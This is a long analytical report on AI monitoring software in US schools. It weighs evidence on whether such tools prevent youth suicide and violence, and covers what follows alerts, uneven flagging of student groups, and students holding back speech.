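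Neosho's eight suicides average two a year, or 40 per 100,000 students. That is about four times the 2021 national rate for ages 10 to 24, which was 11.0 per 100,000 according to *Social Media and Suicide Risk in Youth* (2024). This comparison slightly understates the crisis, because a school district includes small children, who almost never die by suicide. Neosho's rate was ten times the rate for all school-age children, which is roughly 4 per 100,000. GoGuardian's figure may come from a mistake such as dividing all eight deaths by one year's students, which gives 160 per 100,000, about 30 times a yearly rate of 5.5.

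Whether four years without a suicide is remarkable depends on the suicide rate expected without monitoring. The table gives the chance of such a period in a district of 5,000 students, assuming that deaths occur independently.

| Underlying rate per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a year | Chance of none in three years | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (all school ages, roughly) | 0.20 | 55% | 45% |
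| 7 (illustrative) | 0.35 | 35% | 25% |
| 11 (ages 10 to 24, 2021) | 0.55 | 19% | 11% |
| 40 (Neosho during its crisis) | 2.00 | 0.2% | 0.03% |

At a rate of 7 suicides per 100,000 students a year, about one in four districts of Neosho's size would go four years without a suicide. If GoGuardian had 1,000 such customers, about 250 would have that record even if Beacon had no effect, and the company can choose which of them to write about.

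The bottom row is the best argument for Neosho. If students had kept dying at a rate of two a year, four years without a death would have had a one-in-3,000 chance, so something must have changed. But the crisis was also very unusual, since at the illustrative rate only about one in 9,400 districts of this size would have eight or more suicides in four years by chance. Contagion among students is a likelier explanation than bad luck, and a cluster of that kind can end without new software. After an extreme period, the next one is usually closer to normal, a pattern called regression to the mean.

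The timing also weakens the case that the software prevented suicides. Tracy Clements, then the district's director of counselling, places the high rates between 2014 and 2018 in both *This Technology Helps School Counselors Better Support Student Mental Health* (Matte, 2022), which GoGuardian sponsored, and WPTV's *New software warns adults when students search for ways to harm themselves*. The last death she mentions to Matte was in May 2018, 20 months before GoGuardian says the district switched Beacon on, in January 2020. (Clements told Matte it was February 2019, but also "right before the pandemic", so she probably meant early 2020.) If nobody died in between, the suicides had stopped before the district began using the software.

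In Neosho, Clements had also added an anonymous tip line, screening for depression and suicide risk, formal risk assessments and a policy for responding to concerns. The district brought in outside therapists to see students at school and began social and emotional lessons for younger children. Even Clements, who now works for GoGuardian, does not give Beacon full credit, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*.

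Her most useful evidence is that the number of students staff rated "High Risk" fell from almost 50 in the year before Beacon to fewer than 10 after three years of using it, while staff completed about 200 risk assessments a year throughout. These numbers are larger than the number of deaths, and the drop fits the company's argument that Beacon finds children earlier, before a crisis. But the drop could also have happened because the district was recovering from a cluster, or because staff had become less alarmed and rated similar students lower. If Beacon sent counsellors many mild cases and they had time for only 200 assessments, some severe cases may have gone unassessed. A researcher could test these explanations by having outsiders rate old and new case notes with the dates removed, and by comparing Neosho with other Missouri districts that had lost several students.

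### Violence and bullying

*Connect & Redirect to Respect* (University of Chicago Crime Lab, 2019) is the nearest thing to a trial of whether monitoring prevents violence. It evaluated a Chicago programme in which school district analysts searched students' public social media posts for signs of gang conflict or weapons. Students they identified met an adult from the school system, or a police team that did not make arrests, and got referrals to mentoring or counselling. The searches led to interventions with 349 students.

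Between 2015 and 2018, a lottery decided whether many of the schools joined the programme, but officials chose nine of the first 16 because they considered those schools high-need. The researchers kept those nine in the study because dropping them would have left too few students, and later restricted the analysis to high schools. They compared all students at programme schools with all students at comparison schools, whether or not anyone had flagged them. This was sensible because preventing one shooting may also prevent the retaliation.

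| Outcome, second year after the start | Comparison schools | Programme schools | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting victims per 1,000 students | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.13 |
| Out-of-school suspensions per student | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Share of students ever arrested | 10.4% | 10.8% | 0.67 |

Students at programme schools were almost 30% less likely to be shot, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight if the programme had no effect. The gap persisted into the third year, with similar uncertainty. Attendance improved by three to six days a year.

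The misconduct results are less convincing than they look. In the first year, students at programme schools had 48% fewer misconduct incidents than comparison students, but funding delays and software training meant the programme didn't start until the second half of that year. Students at programme schools had also had fewer incidents in the year before their schools joined, an average of 0.57 against 0.92. The researchers adjusted for earlier misconduct, but such a large difference so soon after the programme began suggests that the schools still differed in other ways.

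The Chicago results don't justify buying a classifier that scans private documents, because Chicago's analysts read public posts themselves and had mentoring and counselling to offer. Chicago later switched to a service from SST, a Canadian firm, which officials said was cheaper and better at flagging posts. The school board approved up to $161,400 for it over 13 months, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago Public Schools is monitoring students' social media for 'worrisome behavior'* (2022). The Crime Lab had not evaluated SST's service.

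There appears to be no evidence on whether the commercial products affect violence. Burke and Bloss (2020), in *Social Media Surveillance in Schools*, considered the Chicago study and still found no compelling evidence that social media surveillance could address bullying, suicidal behaviour or violence in schools. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Future of Privacy Forum, cited by the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY, knew of no outside research showing that monitoring tools reduce violence.

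No published study seems to have measured whether monitoring software reduces bullying either. Sellers have less excuse for this gap, because bullying is common enough to make a study practical. A study needs about 2,600 students in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 17% in the share who say they were bullied, and perhaps three times as many after accounting for similarities among students at the same school. A seller with a few hundred customer schools could randomly choose which ones start using the software first and give every student the same anonymous survey at the end of the year. Counting bullying alerts could not replace the survey, because students who know about the software may move their insults to another app.

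### The evidence behind other ways of preventing suicide

A district with a limited budget also needs to know how well the alternatives work. Some have much better evidence than monitoring does, though that evidence is rarely perfect.

The closest comparison with the Beacon preprint is the Garrett Lee Smith programme, which gives US states and tribes federal money for youth suicide prevention, including training for adults who work with young people. *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith youth suicide prevention program* compared counties that held the training with similar counties that did not. A year later, the counties with training had 1.33 fewer suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24. SPRC's *Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* (2019) describes a longer study of 525 counties with the programme, which found a reduction of 0.9 per 100,000 that lasted two years.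 Counties that ran the programme for several years in a row did better still.

In the first study, the researchers also checked adult suicides and young people's deaths from other causes, which training aimed at the young should not change, and found no significant difference in either. The same check would strengthen the Beacon research. If Beacon counties also had fewer adult suicides or youth road deaths in 2021 and 2022, something other than Beacon would probably explain the gap. At the 2021 national rate, Beacon's 26.4% would be about 2.9 fewer deaths per 100,000, more than twice the county programme's first-year effect, so it needs at least as much checking.

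The US crisis line moved to the three-digit number 988 in July 2022, with more money for call centres. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide from then until the end of 2024, 4,372 (11%) fewer than Patel, Liu and Jena expected from earlier trends. England, which made no such change, had no similar fall.

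In the ten states where answered crisis-line calls rose most, by 146%, suicides were 18.2% below the expected number. In the ten where calls rose least, by 24%, suicides were still 10.6% below. If the crisis line had caused the whole decline, the difference between the groups should be much bigger, so part of the decline probably has other causes. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* reports that rates at ages 10 to 24 peaked in 2021 and had fallen by 2024. Any school product introduced around 2021 would therefore have seemed to work in a simple before-and-after comparison.

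Unlike monitoring, school suicide prevention programmes have been tested in randomised trials. Aseltine, James and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program*, randomly assigned 4,133 students in nine high schools to the Signs of Suicide programme or a control group. The programme teaches students to recognise depression and suicide risk in themselves and their friends and to tell an adult. About three months later, participants reported significantly fewer suicide attempts than the control group. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, an overview of systematic reviews, concludes that school programmes probably cut attempts by about 47% and suicidal thoughts by about a third over three to twelve months.

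These trials could be small because they measured suicide attempts, which are far more common than deaths. Their main weakness is that students report their own attempts, and those who have just taken a course may answer differently. The overview rates the evidence that the programmes prevent deaths as low in certainty, and the evidence on unwanted effects as very low.

A measure that sounds sensible may not work. Many US states require suicide-prevention training for school staff, for much the same reason that schools use monitoring, which is that adults who spot danger sooner can act sooner. In *Associations between youth suicide rates and state school personnel suicide prevention training*, Shah-Hartman, Greenawalt and colleagues found no association between these requirements and changes in youth suicide rates. This does not contradict the county results, because a legal requirement may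 lead to little more than an hour of video. But a school could just as easily sign a new monitoring contract and make little use of it.

Some effective measures don't depend on identifying which child is at risk. Campus Safety's *NYU Researchers Identify Most Effective Suicide Prevention Policies* reports on a review that found fewer suicides among young people where laws set stricter age limits for buying guns or required safe storage at home. *Scoping review on prevention of suicidal thoughts and behaviors in adolescents* cites a meta-analysis in which programmes aimed at causes such as depression reduced attempts more than those aimed directly at suicidal behaviour. When an alert comes in, schools can apply both findings by asking the family to lock away guns and medicines and by treating the child's depression as well as the immediate danger.

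### Acting before the proof exists

Many schools don't want to wait for a study of 2.8 million students, and they have good reasons. Joel Stoddard, who has studied young people who died by suicide, told Contemporary Pediatrics that current methods of finding children at risk may miss half of them. The American Academy of Pediatrics lists early detection of suicidal thoughts among the benefits of monitoring. Administrators have also turned to technology partly because schools lack psychologists and counsellors, according to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024).

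Individual cases are also some evidence. The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* describes one in Neosho, where 16-year-old Madi Cholka used her school laptop one night to text a friend that she planned to overdose. The software alerted the head counsellor, who contacted the police, and an officer woke her mother. By then Madi had taken about 15 pills, and they rushed her to hospital. The friend had the same message and might have called for help, but that was not certain.

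Talmage Clubbs, counselling director for the Neosho school district, says that some students deliberately type keywords that trigger Beacon so that a counsellor will call them in, because they don't know how else to reach anyone. This is a benefit, but a school could offer it with a button on every laptop labelled "I want to talk to someone", without scanning what anyone writes.

More cautious experts focus on what happens after an alert. Amelia Vance, then at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Education Week (2021) that schools should not use self-harm monitoring unless they already have robust mental health resources. If a school buys the software because it has too few counsellors, the alerts still go to those few counsellors. Keith Herman, an educational psychologist at the University of Missouri, told The Pitch that rural communities often have too few mental health providers to refer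 children to. He and his colleagues have developed an alternative that starts with a student survey and leads to support, so that schools can help distressed children before they write the kind of message a classifier detects.

A school without enough counsellors would therefore do better to spend any extra money on staff or on a programme like Signs of Suicide. For a school that has the staff, there is a reasonable case for trying monitoring, provided that it doesn't replace anything with better evidence and that somebody measures the results. In Missouri, an academic team is helping to expand another kind of school suicide-prevention programme across the state and will evaluate it at the same time (WashU School of Public Health, 2026).

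Sellers are in an even better position to learn whether monitoring works, because they control when each customer gets a new product. GoGuardian offered Beacon free to all its Admin customers at once in January 2020. If it had switched schools on in random order over two years, it could have compared early and late starters through the whole pandemic, and there would now be much better evidence on whether Beacon saves lives.

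## What happens to students after an alert

Whether an alert helps a child depends on who receives it and what that person can, or must, do next. In the New York Times story about Neosho, an officer woke Madi Cholka's mother before dawn. Something similar happened in Fairfield County, Connecticut, where a couple missed a call on their landline around midnight. Fifteen minutes later, three officers came to the door and asked to see their 17-year-old daughter, whom monitoring software had flagged as at urgent risk of self-harm. Her parents woke her so that the officers could question her about something she had typed on her school laptop. It came from a poem she had written years earlier, and it took a few minutes to establish that the alarm was false. Her mother described the visit as "one of the worst experiences of her life".

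Police visited both families at night, which may well have saved one girl's life but badly frightened the other. Nobody could have told the two alerts apart with certainty from the text alone, but a school can decide how many steps to take before the police are called. In Connecticut, a second call to a mobile phone might have let the parents check on their daughter themselves.

RAND researchers write in Time that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to local police on weekends and holidays, when they have no staff to review them. Schools often see this as the fastest way to get help to a child in crisis. The researchers say that police may be the wrong people for the job, and that police visits can turn violent, especially for young people of colour.

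### When a counsellor or a parent gets the alert

Within weeks of Neosho's first trial of Beacon, Tracy Clements, then the district's director of counselling, got an alert that a student had searched for how much of a medicine it takes to kill someone. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. She arranged help for the student and told The Pitch that she cried the whole way home.

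In one respect this is better evidence for the software than Madi's rescue, because Madi had also told a friend, who might have called for help, while this student had apparently only searched online and told no one. But Clements is the only source for the account, and she now works for GoGuardian.

An alert can also lead to punishment. A teacher told RAND researchers that the school had suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of sending the student to a counsellor. The software could have been right about the student in such a case.

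Telling parents about an alert also carries risk. Jackie Starke manages the free version of Bark for the New Franklin School District in Missouri. She is hesitant about the paid version, which would show alerts to parents, because "sometimes parents are the biggest part of the issue".

The best evidence on how parents react is a survey of users of a family app. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 American parents who had just received a suicide alert about their child from MMGuardian. For 32% of them, the alert was the first sign that the child might be at risk. About 70% opened it within five minutes.

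Most parents then did roughly what a clinician would advise. About three quarters asked the child directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third locked away dangerous items or took similar steps. Very few punished the child, called 911 or went to an emergency room. Nearly a third restricted the child's phone, which a teenager could see as punishment for being unhappy.

Overall, 62% of the parents said the alert had improved their relationship with the child and 35% said it had made no difference. But about a quarter thought it had damaged the child's trust in them, and a child who stops confiding in a parent is harder to help the next time.

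These results probably make the alerts look more helpful than they are. The researchers asked only the parents, and the teenagers might have described the conversations differently. Three quarters of the children had already received mental health care, so these families had more practice than most with such conversations.

The study also left out parents who were not worried. A screening question had already excluded some, and the researchers then dropped another 73 of the 290 parents who completed most of the main survey because they reported no concern. The researchers explain that MMGuardian deliberately makes its suicide alerts very sensitive, so some are triggered by slang or are about another person. The survey therefore describes only families for whom the alert seemed real, and it can't show how false alarms affect families.

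### Arrests in Tennessee and Florida

On 22 August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They teased her about her tanned complexion and called her Mexican, which she is not. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning.

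According to a lawsuit by the student's parents, officers interrogated her, she was strip-searched, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. Lurye reports that a court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

Her mother, Lesley Mathis, called the message "wrong" and "stupid" but blamed the software for picking up words without looking at context. The alert was partly justified, since a person should review a sentence about killing a group of people on a named day, but the reviewers could have read the rest of the conversation. According to court documents described by KRDO, a Colorado television station, Mathis later obtained the full transcript, which showed the teasing. Neither account makes clear whether school officials had read it before they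 called the police.

Tennessee law gave them little discretion anyway. After a former student killed six people at the Covenant School in Nashville in 2023, the state required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Students who made one faced a one-year expulsion unless the superintendent decided otherwise, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. The school board argued in court that it had to suspend the girl and call the police whether or not the threat was serious.

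Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school system had not used the product as intended. He said its purpose is to find early warning signs so that schools can step in before a problem reaches the police, and that he wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". If the school board read the law correctly, though, the school no longer had that choice once the alert arrived. In a state with such a law, every alert about a threat may become a police matter, even if the seller designed the software for early help.

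The families of the girl and another student sued the school board. A federal judge, Aleta Trauger, let the case proceed, finding a "plausible claim" that the suspensions had violated the students' right to due process, ProPublica reports. Her ruling did not address the accuracy of the software.

Tennessee later made such threats a felony. At least 519 students were charged with threats of mass violence in the school year of the Fairview arrest, up from 442 the year before (ProPublica). The youngest was seven. The figures include threats that classmates or teachers reported, so it's unclear from them how many cases began with software. ProPublica also cites a large body of research finding that zero-tolerance measures are not the most effective way to prevent school violence. The state has since changed the law, according to ProPublica.

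In Florida, a teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's own software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours, according to her lawyer, Shahar Pasch. School monitoring played no part, so cancelling a district's monitoring contract would not prevent a case like this one. The alert also bypassed everyone who knew her, including her principal, who might have recognised a bad joke or known something that made it more alarming.

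Schools also hope the software will help them act quickly. Alexa Manganiotis, a student at an arts school in West Palm Beach, learned while interviewing a teacher that two students had typed something threatening about that teacher and then deleted it. Lightspeed Alert had already caught it, and staff took the students away "like five minutes later". That was an excellent result if the threat was real, but Lurye does not report what the investigation found.

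### Involuntary examinations in Polk County

Officers in Polk County, Florida, said at public school board meetings that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in the district over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. They used the Baker Act, a state law that allows a mental health examination against a person's will if the person poses a risk to themselves or others.

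According to Moore in a Lakeland news site's account, officials or police in a Florida school must first make a reasonable attempt to contact a mental health professional, who can examine the student by video. If the professional believes the student is a danger to themselves or others, a hospital can hold the student for up to three days.

Someone therefore judged each of the 72 students dangerous enough to detain after the alert arrived, which suggests that many of the alerts were about real distress. But the rule requires only an attempt to contact a professional, so an officer may have made some of the decisions alone. The published figures don't show how many students a hospital released within hours or how many received treatment afterwards. WUSF's *Students have been called to the office* (2025) reports that critics say offhand remarks often set off these interventions. Nobody has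 published what the 72 students wrote, so that claim can't be checked.

Detaining a child for an involuntary examination can do harm even when the danger is real. Sam Boyd, an attorney at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that very many children remember the examination as traumatic rather than helpful. A child frightened by it may be slower to tell an adult the next time. But a child with a plan and the means to carry it out may be much safer in hospital that night.

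Gaggle accounts for only a small share of Florida's involuntary examinations of minors. In the 2021–22 fiscal year, 21% of the state's 115,239 involuntary examinations, or about 24,000, involved people under 18. Polk's 72 average 18 a year. The district could learn a lot by comparing these students with others it sent to hospital after a worried teacher or parent spoke up. If hospitals released the students Gaggle flagged much sooner, the alerts were probably causing unnecessary detentions.

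### What school staff told RAND

In December 2023 the research organisation RAND published a study of how schools use this software. The study also appeared in a journal as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). The researchers reviewed existing evidence and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents, health care providers and advocates.

According to K-12 Dive, school staff and health care providers described cases in which the software identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would not have found. The providers' accounts carry more weight because the providers had not bought the product and had less reason to defend it. A superintendent made a similar point about students whom staff had not already identified as a concern.

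The interviewees were much less sure about accuracy. They worried about the lack of research and oversight, and about how well the companies protect sensitive data. On workload, the researchers were mainly concerned about schools with too few people to respond to alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the study, told the AP that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention "if you don't have the right number of mental health counselors" (The Independent).

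RAND could not tell from its interviews how many students the software had found in time, or how many schools had suspended a student over an alert. The researchers found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Yet the trade magazine District Administration began its article on the study by saying that almost everyone agrees the tools effectively identify students at risk.

RAND recommends that schools agree in advance who responds to an alert, have counsellors, safety staff, technical staff and school leaders work together, and limit their reliance on the police. It also asks schools to tell families what the software monitors and how to opt out, and to track what follows each alert, including police involvement, discipline and false positives. According to *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*, a post by the California School Boards Association, RAND wants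 governments to fund evidence-based mental health support and companies to share data so that others can evaluate the software.

Tracking what follows each alert is probably the most useful of these steps, because it costs little and would answer many of the questions that Polk County's figures leave open. It would also have shown whether alerts about threats mostly led to counselling or to arrests.

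### Answering 2,000 alerts a week

Littleton Public Schools in Colorado employs one person full-time to read alerts. The district monitors students' Google accounts from third grade and can receive more than 2,000 alerts in a week, according to EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District's Warning System* (2025), a first-person article from the district. The IT staff could not keep up, so the district hired someone who had been a court-appointed advocate for children and had worked with the probation system.

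Many alerts are false alarms. Suicide flags jumped when classes were reading *Romeo and Juliet*, and the word "bomb" set off many alerts when a bomb cyclone hit the state. Some students now add a note to song lyrics asking the software not to flag them. The district considers several hundred alerts a week concerning enough to follow up. If that means 300 to 500, then 15% to 25% of alerts meet the district's own standard.

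One of those alerts led staff to a student who had scheduled a goodbye note to go out at 3:30 p.m., after the student would have left school. Staff got the student help before the school day ended. The case for the software is unusually strong here because the note might otherwise have arrived too late. Staff usually speak to a student within 30 to 45 minutes of a flag.

A reviewer who handles 2,000 alerts in a 40-hour week has 72 seconds for each one. That is enough to dismiss a page about the weather, but serious alerts need much longer. If 300 of them took 15 minutes each, they would fill 75 hours, nearly two more full-time jobs, and presumably counsellors and principals do much of that work. One reviewer is therefore closer to the minimum than to generous staffing.

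The post also covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week. Keeping one person on duty day and night would take more than four full-time posts, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. The alerts in Neosho and Connecticut both came at night, when most districts have to leave alerts to the seller's staff or the police, or leave them unanswered. Several small districts could share a night reviewer, although that person would not know the students.

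The article does not give the reviewer's salary. If the post costs $80,000 a year with benefits, that is more than the $53,000 a year Lawrence paid for Gaggle, and the seller's price is less than half of what a district should budget. Even a free tool can take a lot of staff time. New Franklin pays nothing for Bark, but its roughly 400 students have generated hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, at least 500 per student. Starke says she looks for patterns and gives higher priority to students who set off alerts more often. That makes sense with so many alerts, but a student whose first alert is serious may have to wait.

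Littleton had six student suicides in a four-year period before the pandemic and has had two since. The article does not attribute the drop to any single factor, and some drop would be likely after such a bad period. It also reports that staff now step in far more often while the number of high-level crises has stayed flat. The district takes this as a sign that it is reaching students earlier, but the figures would look the same if the software were finding many mild cases without preventing any severe ones.

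The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) advises schools to have a mental health response plan and written policies on alerts before they acquire the software. A useful plan would name who reads each kind of alert during the day and overnight, and list what that person must check before calling the police. A district with no one assigned to read alerts overnight isn't ready to receive them at night. The plan should also bar staff from punishing a student for a message that shows distress.

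### Which students the software flags more often

Critics most often name four groups of students whom monitoring may treat unfairly, but much of the evidence is about other software or what happened after a flag. The table separates the two, using The Pitch's reporting, the RAND researchers' essay in Time and the study of 14 companies by O'Daffer and colleagues.

| Students | What someone has observed or measured | What critics infer |
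|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ students | Software flagged content such as searches about the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington. Gaggle flagged words like "gay" and "lesbian" until early 2023. | Self-harm alerts also single these students out without good reason |
| Disabled students | In a 2024 survey, 33% of those with a support plan got in trouble for how they responded to staff after a flag, against 27% of other students | The software flags them more often |
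| Students who write in a Black dialect | Tools that screen online comments for hate speech and bullying disproportionately flagged Black students' posts | School products make the same mistakes |
| Students with only a school device | Twelve of 14 companies advertise monitoring around the clock | The software reads more of their private lives and so flags them more |

A higher rate of alerts for one group of students would not by itself prove bias. K-12 Dive cites CDC figures showing that more than 20% of LGBTQ students had attempted suicide, so even a very accurate classifier would probably flag them more often than their classmates. The same holds for disabled students, who are at higher risk of mental health problems according to the Federation of American Scientists.

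Burke and colleagues' survey of parents has the same problem. Parents described 13% of the children as transgender or gender diverse, several times the share among American teenagers. The app may be oversensitive to what these teenagers write, or these teenagers may be in distress more often. Their parents may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

Comparing the share of alerts that are real in each group would help to separate these explanations. Suppose 30 of every 100 alerts about straight students are real, but only 15 of every 100 about LGBTQ students are. LGBTQ students would then sit through more needless interviews for each child helped. If the figure were 30 for both groups, the extra alerts would reflect extra need. No seller or district seems to have published such a comparison. Asking students their sexual orientation for this purpose would create a new privacy risk,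 though an anonymous survey of flagged students could avoid it.

An alert can harm an LGBTQ student even when it is correct. In RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024), Jessica Welburn Paige, one of the study's lead authors, describes students who had to explain flagged searches to school administrators, which revealed their sexuality. In the 2024 survey, 18% of LGBTQ students said the software had outed them or someone they knew.

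The evidence on students who write in a Black dialect comes from classifiers that misread the dialect as hostile in online comments, not from school monitoring. Such a classifier could well make the same mistake in a school chat. A self-harm classifier might instead miss real distress expressed in words that were rare in its training data. If both happened, Black students would get more false alarms about threats and less protection against suicide. Welburn Paige writes cautiously of "concerns" that the algorithms may disproportionately target students of colour.

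The survey also found that 42% of Black students, 33% of Hispanic students and 28% of white students thought schools were more likely to block content associated with students of colour. These figures measure students' beliefs about web filters, so they reveal little about alerts.

The concern that students will be treated unequally after an alert has a firmer basis. American schools already suspend and expel students of colour disproportionately, and several people RAND interviewed feared that alerts would add to this. The researchers found no records of how schools and police respond to alerts, so it is unclear whether a Black student and a white student who write the same sentence get the same response. A district could check by removing names from past alerts, having outsiders recommend a response to each, and comparing their recommendations with what the school did.

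Students who rely on school devices can be wrongly flagged more often even if the classifier is unbiased. Suppose one student uses a school laptop only for classwork and produces 50 scanned items a day, while another has no other computer and produces 150. With a false positive rate of 0.1% over 180 school days, the software would wrongly flag the first student 9 times a year and the second 27 times on average, before any human review.

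Opting out doesn't solve this, because many districts require consent to monitoring before a student can use a school computer, and families that refuse must buy their own. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked The Pitch whether privacy should be "reserved to people who can pay for it". But if monitoring does protect children, it also gives more protection to students who have only a school laptop, because it doesn't cover what their classmates type on their own phones.

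## Measuring whether monitored children hold back

Students who own a phone can keep private messages off the school laptop, and students who don't may stop writing them. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech, searches or requests for help because they think someone is watching. The effect depends on what students believe, so it could continue after a school switches its software off, for as long as students think it is running. The student journalists suing the Lawrence district complain of interference with lawful speech.

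### Holding back, behaving better and moving elsewhere

Schools want monitoring to deter some students, for example from making threats. But students may instead say the same things on a device the school can't see, which is called displacement.

| | On the school account | Elsewhere | For the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilling effect | A student stops looking up help for self-harm | Doesn't look it up anywhere | A harm |
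| Deterrence | A student decides not to send a threat | Doesn't send it anywhere | The intended result |
| Displacement | A student stops telling a friend about suicidal thoughts | Tells the friend on a private phone | A miss |

In all three rows, the software flags less than before, so a falling number of alerts doesn't show which change has happened.

There is some evidence that monitoring deters students or moves their activity elsewhere. *Examining the Examiners* (2021) surveyed about 100 students on software that watches them during online exams, and 63% agreed that it made them less likely to cheat. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Out of Step* (2024) reports that 62% of high school students whose schools filter the web have used workarounds, and students who can get round a filter can presumably also find somewhere unmonitored to write.

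A chilling effect or displacement also means the software finds fewer children in danger. Suppose 100 children in a district are in danger this year, and 60 of them would write about it on a school account. A classifier that catches 90% of those cases finds 54 children. If a third of the 60 go quiet or switch to their phones, it finds 36. The seller's test would still show 90% recall, because it covers only messages the software can scan.

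Precision can fall as well. In the hypothetical district of 10,000 students, the better classifier produced 810 correct flags and 900 false ones, a precision of 47%. If a third of the real messages disappeared, 540 correct flags would remain and precision would drop to about 38%. The total would fall from 1,710 flags to 1,440, which a principal could easily mistake for a sign that students were doing better. If students also stopped writing dark jokes and stories, precision might recover, but the software would still miss the children who were holding back.

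### What students say in polls

The Center for Democracy & Technology has polled high school students about monitoring every year since 2021. In the latest poll, from summer 2025, 888 students said their school monitors them. Monitoring still commonly led to discipline, police contact and outing (revealing a student's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent), but no more often than in 2023–24. Students whose schools also monitor personal devices were more likely to know of someone the police had contacted.

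In the 2023–24 poll, 49% of teachers at monitored schools said a student had got in trouble for something the software detected, compared with 52% a year earlier. Ten percent of students who weren't LGBTQ said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, as did 18% of LGBTQ students. In 2022, 44% of teachers said the police had contacted a student because of a flag, but teachers reported less police involvement two years later.

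Nobody can calculate rates from the students' answers, because the questions also cover other students. One outing in a school of 1,000 could lead hundreds of students to answer yes. But hearing about a classmate's outing could also make students stop writing openly. Parents interviewed by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) said schools had sometimes let information from alerts reach other students, in some cases the entire class.

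The most useful figures on whether students hold back come from the group's *Student Activity Monitoring Software Polling Research Slides* (2021) and *Hidden Harms* (2022). The monitoring chapters of the 2024 and 2025 reports contain none. The table shows the share of students who strongly or somewhat agreed with each statement.

| Because of monitoring, I… | 2021, school monitors (319 students) | 2021, school doesn't monitor or student isn't sure (101) | 2022, school monitors (348) |
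|---|---|---|---|
| don't share my true thoughts or ideas | 58% | 36% | 48% |
| am more careful about what I search for | 80% | 66% | 78% |

The 2021 comparison between the two groups is the best evidence in these polls that monitoring itself makes a difference. The gap on sharing true thoughts is 22 points, or between 11 and 33 allowing for sampling error alone. But the smaller group mixes students at unmonitored schools with students who didn't know whether their school monitored them, and their question was partly hypothetical. Schools that monitor may also differ in other ways, such as being stricter.

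The fall from 58% to 48% the following year is larger than chance would normally produce. Students may have got used to the software, or they may have had less to say on school accounts after returning to classrooms when the pandemic eased. If they had moved their private conversations to their phones by then, some would truthfully have said that they no longer held back.

In 2022, students with disabilities were more likely than other students to say they held back. Among students with learning differences, 60% said they didn't share their true thoughts, compared with 45% of other students. The figure was 67% for students with physical disabilities, but only 48 of them took part. The software may therefore miss more cases in a group that needs help more often.

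### The ACLU survey and the 2019 attitude study

*Digital Dystopia* (Marlow, Greytak and colleagues, 2023) reports a nationally representative survey of 502 students aged 14 to 18, which the polling company YouGov ran for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In the survey, 32% said that school surveillance makes them always feel like they are being watched. 24% were concerned that it limits the resources they feel they can use online, and 27% that schools could use it to discipline them or their friends. One in five worried that it could identify students looking for reproductive health care.

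More students reported good feelings about surveillance than bad ones. It made 40% feel safe and 34% protected, while 14% felt anxious, 15% exposed and 13% paranoid. The ACLU, which campaigns against these products, suggests that the students who feel safe may have a false sense of security. That may be right, since the evidence that the products protect anyone is weak, but the positive answers are as genuine as the negative ones. The survey covers surveillance in general, including cameras, so some students could have been thinking of cameras rather than monitoring software.

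The ACLU also held focus groups with more than three dozen students. Some said that because of surveillance they avoid letting educators hear that they are in foster care, suffering abuse or struggling with their mental health. This would be the most serious kind of chilling effect, because adults would learn less from the children themselves. If 30 of 100 children in danger would have told a teacher, and 10 of them now keep quiet, the software has to find more than 10 children whom nobody else has noticed for the school to identify more of them than it would have without monitoring.

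Preventing violence depends on the same trust. Marlow and colleagues cite a US Secret Service investigation of planned school shootings, most of which failed because other students reported their concerns to the school or local authorities. A sample of three dozen students can show that some teenagers avoid teachers for this reason, but it is too small to estimate how many do.

Burke, Triplett and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity*, measured support for monitoring rather than whether it makes children hold back. In October 2019 they surveyed 206 people aged 18 to 22, 205 parents, 77 teachers and 41 administrators about schools scanning students' public social media posts. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, average support was 3.8 among the young adults, 4.9 among parents and teachers, and 4.8 among administrators.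 The young adults were also the most polarised.

Supporters in every group usually gave safety as their reason. Opponents doubted that monitoring works, objected to the loss of privacy or feared discrimination. Young adults also worried that monitoring would damage trust between students and schools. But their average age was 21, so most had probably left school and were remembering or imagining surveillance there. The researchers measured opinions, not behaviour, and a student can support monitoring and still avoid writing anything personal on a school laptop.

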